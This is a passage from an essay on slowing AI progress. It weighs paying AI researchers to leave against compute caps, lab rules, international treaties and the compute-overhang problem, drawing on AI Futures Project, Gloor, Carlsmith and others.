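Even so, AI Futures Project argues that early restraint sets a precedent and gives institutions practice, and that people who plan to slow down later may never do it. Its members are confident that governments should act firmly by the time companies would rather fire all their software engineers than give up AI. Their median estimates for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about how much good an aggressive slowdown would do today.

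By the time delay is most valuable, AI may be doing most of the research, and paying people to leave would then barely slow progress unless the remaining human jobs had become the bottleneck. A two-year programme that began in early 2027 would also end in early 2029, so the researchers could return just as a slowdown was becoming most useful. To buy delay later, a funder could sign researchers up now and pay them to leave only when AI reached an agreed level. But by then they might be richer, more excited about the work, or no longer needed.

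### Compute overhang

A slowdown may also make later progress faster. Suppose a government bans very large training runs for six months. Meanwhile, chip makers keep improving their products and researchers keep finding better methods. If training compute normally grows four- to fivefold a year, the first run after the ban could be about twice as big as the last one before it. The unused capacity that builds up during the ban is called an overhang.

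In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof argues that after a pause, progress would snap back towards its old path, though not all the way. The value of a pause therefore depends on how long the world spends in the "critical window", the range of capabilities where preparation does the most good. If a short pause ends before the window and the snapback happens inside it, the world has less time there than it would have had otherwise. While the pause lasts, a growing overhang also makes it cheaper for others to reach the forbidden level and increases the reward for whoever breaks the rule first.

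Gloor (2023), in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, distinguishes a period in which companies spend more and more on each big training run from a later one in which they have reached the most they will pay and runs grow mainly because chips get cheaper. Getting through the first period quickly might therefore make progress slower in the second, when the systems are more dangerous. Gloor doesn't think this is a good enough reason to leave compute unrestricted.

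A buyout should create a smaller overhang than a training ban, because labs would keep using their chips. Instead, ideas that nobody has found yet would build up. On the earlier figures, which leave out AI's help, half the shortfall would disappear within eleven months of the researchers' return, so the 6.6 hours would shrink to a little over three. Delaying better products might also shrink the overhang by reducing what labs earn and how many chips they buy.

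Part of the objection applies only to short pauses. felipecalerof recommends a slowdown that begins before the critical window, lasts through it and still allows some progress, which releases part of the pressure. AI Futures Project thinks the problem is more serious for treaties than for American rules, because a treaty could leave chips unused for years, and they would be "dry tinder" if the treaty collapsed. Its treaty plan therefore includes mutually assured compute destruction, a threat to destroy the chips that is meant to deter either side from using them to race ahead.

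### Other ways to buy time

Most of the 2026 proposals act on compute. AI Futures Project lists AI researchers among the possible targets of a slowdown, but none of its four main options for the US government targets them:

1. Companies stop improving their best models for a while, for example because they have to use all their compute to serve customers.
2. Companies use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for capabilities. They publish the results of the safety research, so a company that secretly used it to improve its models would be helping its rivals.
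3. Companies may use AI to help with AI research only if they finished training it at least nine months earlier.
4. Outside assessors estimate how much risk each company is running, and the government sets a limit.

The figures are examples, and the project would choose between the second and third options instead of using both.

Limits on compute could slow research far more than any realistic buyout. Suppose a rule cut research compute by 90%. With labour's share at 0.3 and the middle assumption about substitution (σ = 1), research input would fall by 80%. A funder would have to remove 99.5% of researchers for the same effect. The rule would also apply to new labs and to AI systems doing research, so the replacement problem would be much smaller. Companies could still earn money from their existing models, which should make them less hostile.

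felipecalerof prefers a hard cap on research compute combined with a tax that rises as companies approach it. A ban on new data centres would be cruder, since it would also hold back useful applications such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures.

AI Futures Project expects American rules to delay AI progress by a year or so at most if China doesn't slow down too. An international agreement could delay it by years or even decades. The group's plan for such an agreement, described in Axios' *First look*, would delay superintelligence until 2040 through a slowdown that the United States and China could both verify.

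None of this is easy to get. Axios mentions a gridlocked Congress and tension with China as obstacles, and Kokotajlo told Axios that the plan was worth recommending even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. The table shows how many percentage points a $1 billion campaign must add to the chance of a slowdown to match the expected delay from a $1 billion buyout.

| Length of the slowdown | To match 6.6 hours | To match 26 days |
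|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.15 points | 14 points |
| One year | 0.075 points | 7 points |
| Ten years | 0.0075 points | 0.7 points |

On the evidence-based estimate, a billion dollars is better spent on a campaign for a one-year slowdown than on the buyout if the campaign raises the chance of that slowdown by more than about one in 1,300. That seems easy to achieve with so much money. On the optimistic estimate, the campaign would have to raise the chance by more than seven percentage points, so the buyout might well be the better use of the money.

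An agreement with China may be less hopeless than the usual picture of an arms race suggests. In an example from Carlsmith, the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country whose rival is rushing would want to rush too. But if the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so both countries may prefer to wait as long as each trusts the other. An agreement to wait would then be much easier to sustain than one that both sides always want to break, provided that both believe in the danger.

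Pressure for regulation may also come from people who never think about extinction. *The AGI awakeness valley of doom* describes how public anger about many different harms could lead to tougher rules and less government support for AI companies.

Some ways of delaying AI are very cheap. *Ways to buy time*, the 2022 follow-up to Larsen and his co-authors' post, proposes demonstrating dangerous behaviour in real models, talking to researchers at the labs one at a time, and holding events where they meet safety researchers. It suggests that one or two very good teams could organise all the events the field needs. A million dollars spent on the evidence-based buyout delays AI by about 24 seconds, so a small team with the same budget wouldn't have to achieve much to do better. Clumsy outreach could also do harm by annoying the researchers it is meant to persuade.

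A buyout has the advantage of needing no new law or agreement between governments. Carlsmith worries that an international slowdown could put too much power over AI in too few hands, or let authoritarian governments gain ground. Paying volunteers to leave gives no one that kind of power, although a buyout limited to Western labs would still help their foreign rivals a little.

The two approaches could also share staff. AI Futures Project's rules depend on auditors who can tell whether a job running on a lab's chips is serving customers, doing safety research or trying to build the next model. Few people outside the labs could do that well. A funder willing to pay a pretraining engineer $4 million to leave could pay her to leave and train as an auditor, and would still get the few minutes of delay.
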